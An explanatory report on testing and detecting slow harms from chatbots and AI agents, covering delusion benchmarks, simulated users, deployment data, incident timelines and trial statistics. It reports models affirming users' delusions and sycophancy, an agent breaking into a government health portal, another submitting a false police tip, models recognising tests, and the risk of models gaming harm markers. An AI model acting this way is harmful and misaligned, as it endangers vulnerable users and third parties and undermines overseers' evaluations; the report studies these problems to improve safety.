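In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) spread a similar decline over 30 messages and sent one a day to each of 15 models. Their user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and grows more suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

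Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4, the safest model in Au Yeung and colleagues' test. The two tests use different scripts and scoring, so length may not fully explain the different results. Still, a model that resists a delusion introduced over 12 steps may fail to resist one introduced over 30 smaller steps.

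Recognising the crisis didn't guarantee a good response. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised it consistently from day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, when the user's experiences were still mild. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily change in a second run.

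This experiment probably didn't need to take a month. The time between messages doesn't itself affect a language model, so 30 messages sent in an hour should get much the same replies as 30 sent over a month, unless the product tracks the date or its maker changes the model. The test was informative because it moved in small steps, and testers can take those steps without waiting.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* tested five models using a long role-play between a researcher and a chatbot. The researcher spent 116 turns playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The models received none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly, sometimes admitting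 mistakes in the earlier replies, which they treated as their own.

A longer conversation history made some models worse and others better, whereas raising the temperature speeds up the ageing of every chip, though by different amounts. Testers therefore can't estimate how a model will behave in long conversations by testing it on short ones and multiplying by a standard factor.

### Language models that play the user

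A scripted user says the same things whatever the chatbot replies, so researchers have another language model play a user who reacts. *AI induced psychosis* describes one such test, Spiral-Bench, in which the model Kimi K2 plays a curious, over-eager "seeker" who eventually rants about delusional beliefs.

The most thorough test of this kind is in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It used 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Sonnet 4.5 also scored the chatbots' individual replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations.

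Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns. This experiment is possible only with a simulated user, because a real person can't be returned to an earlier point in a conversation and given a different reply.

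These figures do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the simulated user to provoke a failure and let it end the conversation once it had one. Part of the increase over ten turns may therefore come from persistent provocation, though the same set-up with healthy simulated users produced much less concerning behaviour.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how realistic 488 exchanges with simulated users were. The clinicians said that 44 per cent read as genuine, another 36 per cent were broadly plausible and only 1 per cent were clearly artificial. But an exchange can sound right even if the course of the illness is wrong. A psychiatrist could recognise every message as something a manic patient might write and still not know whether a real patient would get from the first to the last in an hour or in two months.

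Weilnhammer and colleagues built their test on Petri, a program that uses language models to play users in safety audits. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved on real WildChat conversations, then compared the result with the models' published Petri scores. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, so simulated users may be good enough to show which of two models is safer. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that common faults such as made-up facts determine both rankings and neither measures rare, serious failures.

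A chatbot may also realise that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which one recognised the audit, but a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the tests for scheming when asked, but it had raised the possibility of being tested in its own reasoning in only 27 per cent of them.

The deeper problem in testing for slow harm is that a simulated user can't be harmed. A developer could instruct a model to play a lonely widower through 200 simulated days of conversation and fill in a loneliness questionnaire for each month. The test would be over by the evening, but the scores would reflect what the model had learned about how lonely widowers talk and whatever the developer's instructions implied about how people change. If people who talk to a chatbot for six months change in a way nobody has written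 about yet, the simulated widower can't change that way.

Researchers could find out how serious this is by having simulated users repeat a long trial that real people have already completed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, a warm chatbot lost most of its advantage over a cold one within a month. If simulated users produced a similar decline without any information about the result, developers would have some reason to trust them on questions that no trial has answered. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not attempt this, and they describe their simulated users as approximations not calibrated against real patients. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* used a human instead, partly because of doubts that a language model could stay coherent for long as a person in crisis.

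### A simulated year for an agent

Compressing time is much easier for agents, because an agent's surroundings can be software. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with 500 dollars, pays a daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. When it has nothing left to do, it ends the day and the program jumps to the next morning. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year. If a run takes two days of computing, time passes about 180 times faster than in a real shop, more than twice the acceleration of the heated chip.

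This acceleration is real for errors that grow with the amount of work, because the agent does summarise its records and act on its own old notes. In the first version, the sudden breakdowns in some runs, for instance after an agent misread a delivery date, showed no clear link to when the context window filled up. A test that stopped after the agent's first or second summary could therefore miss them.

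The customers are less realistic. In Vending-Bench, an equation decides how many drinks they buy, so they can't learn that the shopkeeper is easily persuaded and tell others. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, the customers were employees, who talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss.

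A more realistic approach is to rebuild the surroundings from records of real work. An unreleased coding agent can't safely repeat old tasks on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave the imitating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell the imitation from the real session. The imitation passed for real 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

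That result covers only the last turn of each session. Over a simulated year, the agent's choices would take it further from the records, and the imitating model would have to make up more of the world each week. Nobody has shown that the simulation would stay realistic for that long.

Agents can also often tell when a task is artificial. When asked to classify runs from SWE-Bench, a standard coding test, GPT-5.2 identified all of them as tests. An agent may behave well in a simulated shop partly because it has noticed that the shop isn't real.

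### What each method leaves out

None of these methods covers effects that pass between many people, such as employers learning to distrust polished cover letters. The table compares the methods on the other slow mechanisms.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of ordinary conversations (Deployment Simulation) | Real requests, including those of long-term users, and the new model's next reply | How users respond to the new model, and failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages |
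| Replay of harmful conversations (*DelusionEval*) | The effect of several hundred earlier messages on the chatbot | Persistent memory between conversations, and any change in the user that the new model would cause |
| Fixed scripts (Au Yeung and colleagues; Sterna and colleagues) | A gradual decline that is identical for every model | A user who reacts, and the real pace of an illness |
| Simulated users (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | Two-way escalation over about ten turns | Lasting change in a person, and events outside the chat such as lost sleep or lost friends |
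| Simulated businesses (Vending-Bench) | Errors that build up through summaries, stored notes and repeated tasks | Changes that the designers didn't foresee, customers who learn to exploit the agent, and owners who stop checking its work |

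## What developers can see of long-term effects

A company with a chatbot on the market can observe real people using it for months, which it can't do in a laboratory test. It has their messages and the chatbot's replies, and it can see how often each person logs in and which replies they rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It can also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

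These records don't show whether a user is sleeping, has lost a job or has received a diagnosis unless the user mentions it. Even a full transcript is a poor guide to someone's mental state. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write nearly the same words while one is calm and the other highly agitated, and that the patients at greatest risk sometimes say the least.

Companies also get no feedback from people who have left. Suppose 1,000 people try a new feature and it harms 100 of them. The harmed users give a thumbs-up to 30 per cent of replies and the others to 80 per cent, so the approval rate is 75 per cent. If all the harmed users leave within six months, approval will rise to 80 per cent and the feature will appear to have improved.

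Deletion rules shorten the record further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wanted to study a year of past conversations with Anthropic's Claude for *Who's in Charge?*, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. They had to use conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer but which may not be typical. If a company deleted conversations after 30 days and heard in May about the woman from the first section, it could read her April conversations, but not those from January to March, when she stopped asking her colleagues what they thought.

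Developers cannot see some uses of their models at all. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude's consumer service, and OpenAI's main sample for conversation replay also excluded business customers. A company that publishes a model for people to run on their own computers does not receive their conversations, so it learns of a harm that develops slowly only if somebody else reports it.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

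OpenAI had plenty of data about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it, most of it favourable. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher information, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which of its replies a model learns to imitate during training. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

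The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

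OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

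The delusions took months longer to be noticed, but some of the harm was already happening that April. The 16-year-old in California had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts before he died that month, according to Morrin and colleagues. They also describe a 25-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who provoked the police into killing him the same month. ChatGPT had told him that it was a woman OpenAI had killed and that he should be angry.

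Restoring the old model removed a fault that had been in public release for a few days, but it could do little for people whose conversations had been going wrong for months. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance by then, but it said in May that their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. In October it announced that it would add tests for emotional reliance, and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard pre-release tests.

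### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appear.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

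One user can appear in more than one row. For suicide, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve, because a detector that catches most cases of something so rare will also raise false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flags would be right. These error rates are invented, but they show why the true figures could be well below the published ones. The detector will also miss people who show no signs in what they write.

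The same publication reports that OpenAI's newest model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations. In an automated check of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, 92 per cent of the model's replies met the standards, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI measured only replies and did not report whether fewer users became ill.

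Anthropic studied a broader problem, disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their judgements and actions don't fit their own values. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user. No researcher read individual users' conversations.

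Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. The rate was one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, such as sending a partner a message Claude had written. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

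The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Moderate distortion of reality was about five times as common as severe distortion. If the model mistakenly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it called severe.

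Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that the user had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

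Developers would not have found the distorted beliefs from user ratings either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher rate of thumbs-up than average. The rate was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. It fell below average only when users had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often said they regretted. Training on those ratings would reward some of the conversations that developers most need to prevent.

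Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, did not have this bias, but it did not correct the problem either. For each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, the researchers generated 32 replies and chose the one the preference model scored highest. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random.

### What a weekly rate leaves out about a person

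OpenAI's figures don't show whether the roughly 560,000 users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week are the same people every time. If they are, the total for the year is also about 560,000, and many of them probably have long illnesses. If they are different people each week, the total is about 29 million. A hospital planner would treat these as two different problems.

Rating conversations one at a time can also miss a pattern spread over several. Sharma and colleagues rate the delegation of actions as severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. Suppose a man asks Claude on Monday whether to confront his landlord, on Wednesday what to write to his manager, and on Friday whether to visit his sister. Each request might count as mild in its own conversation, but a reader who saw a month of such requests would notice that he was no longer making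 decisions by himself.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying each user's conversations as a whole instead, which would mean keeping and linking more of them.

Monthly rates can show a trend but not its cause. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users may have confided more as they got used to Claude. More of the people rating conversations may have been vulnerable, or users may have had fewer ordinary faults to complain about as the models improved. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it.

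### How many users would fall ill anyway

In the general population, about 27 adults in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and they fall ill at that rate, the number of new cases in a year is

900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 239,000

or about 4,600 a week, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone's mental health. A reporter looking for people who became psychotic while using a chatbot would have thousands of new cases to choose from every week.

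The 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, which gives 3,800 to 5,500 new cases a week. The real uncertainty is greater because the expected number depends on who uses ChatGPT. Incidence differs a lot between countries and is higher among men, young people and ethnic minorities.

A serious effect could go undetected within that range. If ChatGPT doubled the risk of psychosis for the 1 per cent of users who talk to it most, it would cause about 46 extra cases a week, or 2,400 a year. The weekly total would rise by 1 per cent, too small an increase to detect from the total alone.

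OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent would be 630,000 people a week among 900 million users, far more than 4,600. The two numbers measure different things, because OpenAI's count includes mania, people who have been ill for years and false alarms. It may also include brief psychotic experiences, such as hearing a voice that nobody else hears. About 2.3 per cent of people have their first such experience in a given year, which would be nearly 400,000 people a week among ChatGPT's users. For most of them, the experiences don't persist.

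To separate an effect of chatbots from the background, researchers need to compare illness rates among people with different exposure. Developers know how much each person uses the chatbot but not who falls ill, and health services have the diagnoses but rarely know about the chatbot. If someone could join the two, the number of people needed in each group, followed for a year, would be roughly

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

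where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of illness in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a doubling of risk, from 26.6 to 53.2 per 100,000, each group needs about 88,000 people. To detect a 10 per cent increase, each needs about 6.2 million.

Heavy use in the week before a diagnosis may be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause, and a large sample alone can't show which. Researchers would have to classify people by their use well before anyone fell ill, and compare groups with similar psychiatric histories.

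### Agent incidents found months later

When an AI agent does something it shouldn't on a computer, it usually leaves a record the same day. After that, the problem goes undiscovered only because nobody notices the record, and the two cases below show how long that can last. Both agents were running in their developers' internal tests or training, not in a product.

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

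| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
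| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and said it should have responded better.

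The onset delay was zero, so the first 54 days were the time it took to find the breach. OpenAI found it by going back over billions of agent runs. Nobody can read that many, but software can search them. A detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs, which a team could review in a few weeks. If the detector ran every day, the team could spread out the reviews and catch a breach soon after it happened. The next 29 days, between OpenAI's own record and its email, were unrelated to detection.

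In the other, smaller incident, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

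### Deadlines for reporting

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. With a 15-day limit counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but this would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover a breach that hurt nobody. Any report would also go to Californian officials, not the Australian government.

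These laws are even less suited to slow harm to users. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, which could cover a psychotic episode. But a company would first have to connect the episode to its model, and it can seldom do that for an individual because thousands of its users fall ill every week for other reasons.

### Following patients and users

Morrin and colleagues propose a register of suspected cases, with donated transcripts linked to health records. Researchers could use it to follow outcomes that developers can't see, including hospital admissions, changes of medication, self-harm and detention under mental health law. The aim is to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

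A register of suspected cases doesn't show what share of users are harmed. Clinicians who have read about chatbots will ask about them more often, so the count will rise even if the harm doesn't. To estimate the share, researchers would also need transcripts and health records from heavy users who stayed well. Donated transcripts are also incomplete, because people who never regain insight into their illness are unlikely to donate them.

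A developer could also measure changes in its users directly. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to keep talking. A developer could ask a random sample of users these questions every month, though the people in most trouble might ignore them.

Developers could also keep a control group on an older version for a long period. If OpenAI did this with 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users for a year, the group would contain nine million people, enough to detect a 10 per cent rise in psychosis under the new version. But the company would have to find out which users had become ill. Comparing thumbs-up ratings for a year instead of a week would repeat the mistake of April 2025, because users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations favourably.

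Outsiders currently cannot check most of the companies' figures. Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to classify conversations, so another developer could apply the same measure to its own chatbot and compare the results. This is easier to arrange than giving outsiders access to the conversations, but it relies on each company to run the test and report the result honestly.

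According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore and colleagues want tests for delusional spirals before release, more openness about how companies tune their models for safety, filters that detect harmful conversations, and clear rules for what happens when a user seems likely to hurt someone. They accept that privacy concerns could stand in the way of the filters.

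The objection is strong. To track a user's decline, a company would have to keep months of that person's most private conversations together and infer an illness from them. Hackers could steal that file, and a court could demand it in a divorce. If the detector were as imprecise as the hypothetical one above, eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong, so alerting relatives or emergency services after every flag would mostly expose people who were well. Some people in real distress would stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who might have no one else to confide in.

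Researchers can resolve much of this by asking for consent early enough. Morrin and colleagues want any link between transcripts and health records to require informed consent, with names stored separately and strict limits on who can see the data. Someone who already believes that the company is imprisoning a conscious chatbot is unlikely to share a transcript with it. Recruiting a panel of volunteers who consent while they are well, and can withdraw at any time, would avoid this problem. Volunteers are not typical users, but with a panel of about 200,000 regular users, half of them heavy users, researchers could detect a doubling of risk within about a year.

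## Which part of the waiting time faster research can shorten

Even a panel of that size would need about a year to produce a result. Laboratories are getting faster, partly because AI now does some of their work, but this shortens only some parts of such a wait.

### The four parts of a wait

The developer changed the chatbot nine months after the woman began confiding in it in January. Her isolation began after two months (onset delay), and her sister noticed it two months later (growth). It took another three months for somebody to connect the change in her with the chatbot (recognition), and two more for the developer to change it (repair).

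Faster laboratory work directly shortens recognition and repair. If both went ten times faster, they would take about two weeks instead of five months, and the whole wait would fall from nine months to four and a half. More participants or better questionnaires could shorten the growth stage, but none of these changes would make her isolation begin sooner.

The gain is much smaller when most of the wait comes before anyone could detect the harm. Suppose a failure takes 12 months of observation and two months of repair. If repair becomes ten times faster, the wait falls from 14 months to

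12 + 2/10 = 12.2 months

which saves 13 per cent. Even instant repair would leave 12 months. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part used to take.

A tenfold speed-up is also more than anyone has measured. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined research at Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The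 estimate also describes progress in capabilities, and repairs to a model's behaviour may speed up less. If repairs did double in speed, the 14 months would become 13.

Confirming that a repair works can take far longer than making it. If the harm takes 12 months to appear, a trial of the repaired model must also run for 12 months to confirm that the harm is gone. With a two-month repair, the full cycle lasts 12 + 2 + 12 = 26 months, and making the repair ten times faster shortens it to 24.2 months.

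Extra laboratory effort helps most with faults that already exist but haven't been found. Anthropic recently delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security work during the delay, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues were already present, so how soon Anthropic found them depended on how many people and programs were looking.

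### When more participants buy time

For a harm that grows steadily from the first day, a large enough trial can replace months of waiting. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people. The difference between the group averages has a standard error (its typical random error) of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Rearranging gives

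n ≈ 15.7 / d²

If the effect grows by 0.1 standard deviations a year, then after t months d = 0.1 × t/12, and

n ≈ 226,000 / t²

A trial half as long therefore needs four times as many people. The table compares this steady harm with two others that also reach 0.1 standard deviations at 12 months. One grows with the square of time, so it starts slowly. The other starts after a fixed delay of six months and then grows steadily.

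| Length of trial | Steady growth | Growth with the square of time | Nothing for six months, then steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 226,000 per group | 33 million | No number is enough |
| 3 months | 25,000 | 402,000 | No number is enough |
| 6 months | 6,300 | 25,000 | No number is enough |
| 9 months | 2,800 | 5,000 | 6,300 |
| 12 months | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,570 |

The ICH E1 guideline sets a separate minimum for patients treated for a year for the reason shown in the right-hand column. While the effect is zero, the formula divides by zero.

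A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily put 226,000 people in each group. But a steady effect after one month is only 0.0083 standard deviations, or 0.08 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, and even a small bias can be larger. If 1 per cent of the chatbot group are one standard deviation lonelier than average and stop answering, the group's average falls by about 0.01 standard deviations. This would hide the whole effect, and recruiting more people wouldn't help, because the bias doesn't shrink as the trial grows.

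Better measurement can also save time. If researchers add one questionnaire at the start and its scores have a correlation r with the final ones, adjusting for them multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the study needs 36% as many people. Alternatively, the same 1,570 people per group could reveal a steadily growing effect after 12 × √0.36 = 7.2 months instead of 12.

### Rofecoxib and the disputed 18 months

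The table is based on knowing the shape of the harm. In practice, researchers infer it from the data, and it can be hard to tell a delayed onset from a shortage of cases.

The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The trial followed people whose colon adenomas had been removed, 1,287 on rofecoxib and 1,299 on a placebo, for an average of about two and a half years. The review *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates as 1.5 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo.

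According to the published report, the extra risk began at 18 months, and Merck maintained that shorter use did not raise risk. The *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the report in 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, the correction acknowledged a misstatement about the test behind the 18-month claim, and the journal's statistical consultant said that the data could not show that shorter use was safe. In a letter quoted by HealthDay, a medical news service, the cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that the two groups' event curves began to separate "generally within four to six months".

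The trial had too few events to establish whether rofecoxib raised the risk immediately or only after a delay. If it had raised the risk from the first day, at the rates above, researchers would expect about ten events on rofecoxib and five on placebo in the first six months. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the trial would have had only about a one in five chance of reaching statistical significance by then. By 18 months the expected counts are 29 and 15, and the chance is still only a little better than even. An immediate doubling of the risk could therefore easily have looked like a delayed one, but a true delay of a few months would also fit.

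Side effects also led 32 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 25 per cent of those on the placebo to stop treatment, and the statistician Stephen Lagakos warned that these departures may have biased the estimates. For instance, if the patients most prone to heart trouble left early, the drug would look safer in its first months than it was.

Much of the delay with rofecoxib came from slow recognition of the harm. An earlier trial, VIGOR, published in 2000, gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or another painkiller, naproxen, for an average of about seven months. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had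 to prevent more than three-quarters of heart attacks. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2002 analysis that drew on unpublished data from the American drug regulator found a significant increase in serious blood-clot events, but rofecoxib stayed on sale for two more years.

Old medical records from Britain show the same pattern. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* re-analysed 3,218 cases of serious heart and circulatory trouble among people who had taken rofecoxib, comparing current users with past ones. In data from the drug's first two years on the market, current users' risk was 48 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With three years of data, the difference was 46 per cent and statistically significant, mainly because the third year added more cases. Pooling records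 from several countries might have supplied those cases a year sooner.

A chatbot trial that first finds a significant rise in loneliness in the ninth month may have been too small to detect the effect earlier, so its result doesn't show that the first eight months are safe.

### Early markers that point the wrong way

An early marker could in principle also let researchers avoid waiting for the harm to appear. But the marker has to move in the same direction as the harm, and a product's early effects can be the opposite of its late ones.

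Suppose a chatbot comforts people at first but slowly replaces their friends. As a made-up example, let its effect on loneliness after t months, in standard deviations, be

−0.06 + 0.02t

After one month, users are less lonely than the comparison group by 0.04 standard deviations. After three months there is no difference, and after 12 months users are lonelier by 0.18. A one-month trial with 9,800 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant benefit, and one with 100,000 in each group would almost always find it. The extra participants would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Following about 480 people per group for a year would be enough to find the harm.

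Real effects have faded like this, as the appeal of emotional conversations did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A trial of celecoxib, a drug in the same class as rofecoxib, reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months than with other painkillers. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators already had the full 12 months of data, which showed no advantage, and did not disclose them.

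Measuring the effect several times gives some protection against extrapolating from an early result. In the made-up example, the benefit shrinks from 0.04 after one month to 0.02 after two, so a developer who saw this should not assume that the first month's benefit will last the rest of the year. But two early measurements aren't enough to tell whether the benefit will level off at zero or turn into harm.

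A marker may also predict one harm but not another. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that in the VIGOR trial rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel injuries, which its makers had designed it to avoid. A developer who checked only whether a companion app caused distress at parting would not learn whether it weakened its users' judgement.

To establish a marker, researchers need several products, or versions of one product, for which they know both the early reading and the late outcome, so they have to wait out the full delay at least once. After that, each new version might need only weeks of testing, as long as the marker still predicts the harm. It may stop doing so if developers train models to score well on the marker. For example, a chatbot could learn to avoid the phrases that a detector of emotional dependence counts and still leave its users just as dependent.

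### The case for faster learning

Faster research may shorten the parts of the wait that don't depend on how long a failure takes to develop, because software can now read more transcripts than a research team could. For Moore and colleagues, a language model labelled 391,562 messages. At 20 seconds a message, one person would need about 2,200 hours to do the same work, which is more than a year of full-time reading. This speed may matter a great deal for delusions, where much of the delay came from slow recognition.

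Running trials at the same time also shortens the total wait, though each trial takes as long as before. If a developer tests five possible remedies for sycophancy for three months each, the last result arrives after 15 months when the trials run one after another, but after three months when they run together. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,570 people in each group, or 9,420 for five remedies and one comparison group, plus a few thousand more to allow for chance findings among the five.

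Researchers can avoid the wait if existing data already covers the period they need. A company that suspects its product of causing a slow harm might have two years of conversations from people who used it throughout, and could check them for the harm the same afternoon. The 2002 analysis of VIGOR worked this way. This method requires that somebody kept the data and recorded the right outcome.

Understanding why a harm occurs would save the most time. If researchers established that long conversations become dangerous because a chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier delusional replies, they could test each new model for this behavior within hours. Years of experience with earlier models would help them assess the next one, provided it caused the harm in the same way.

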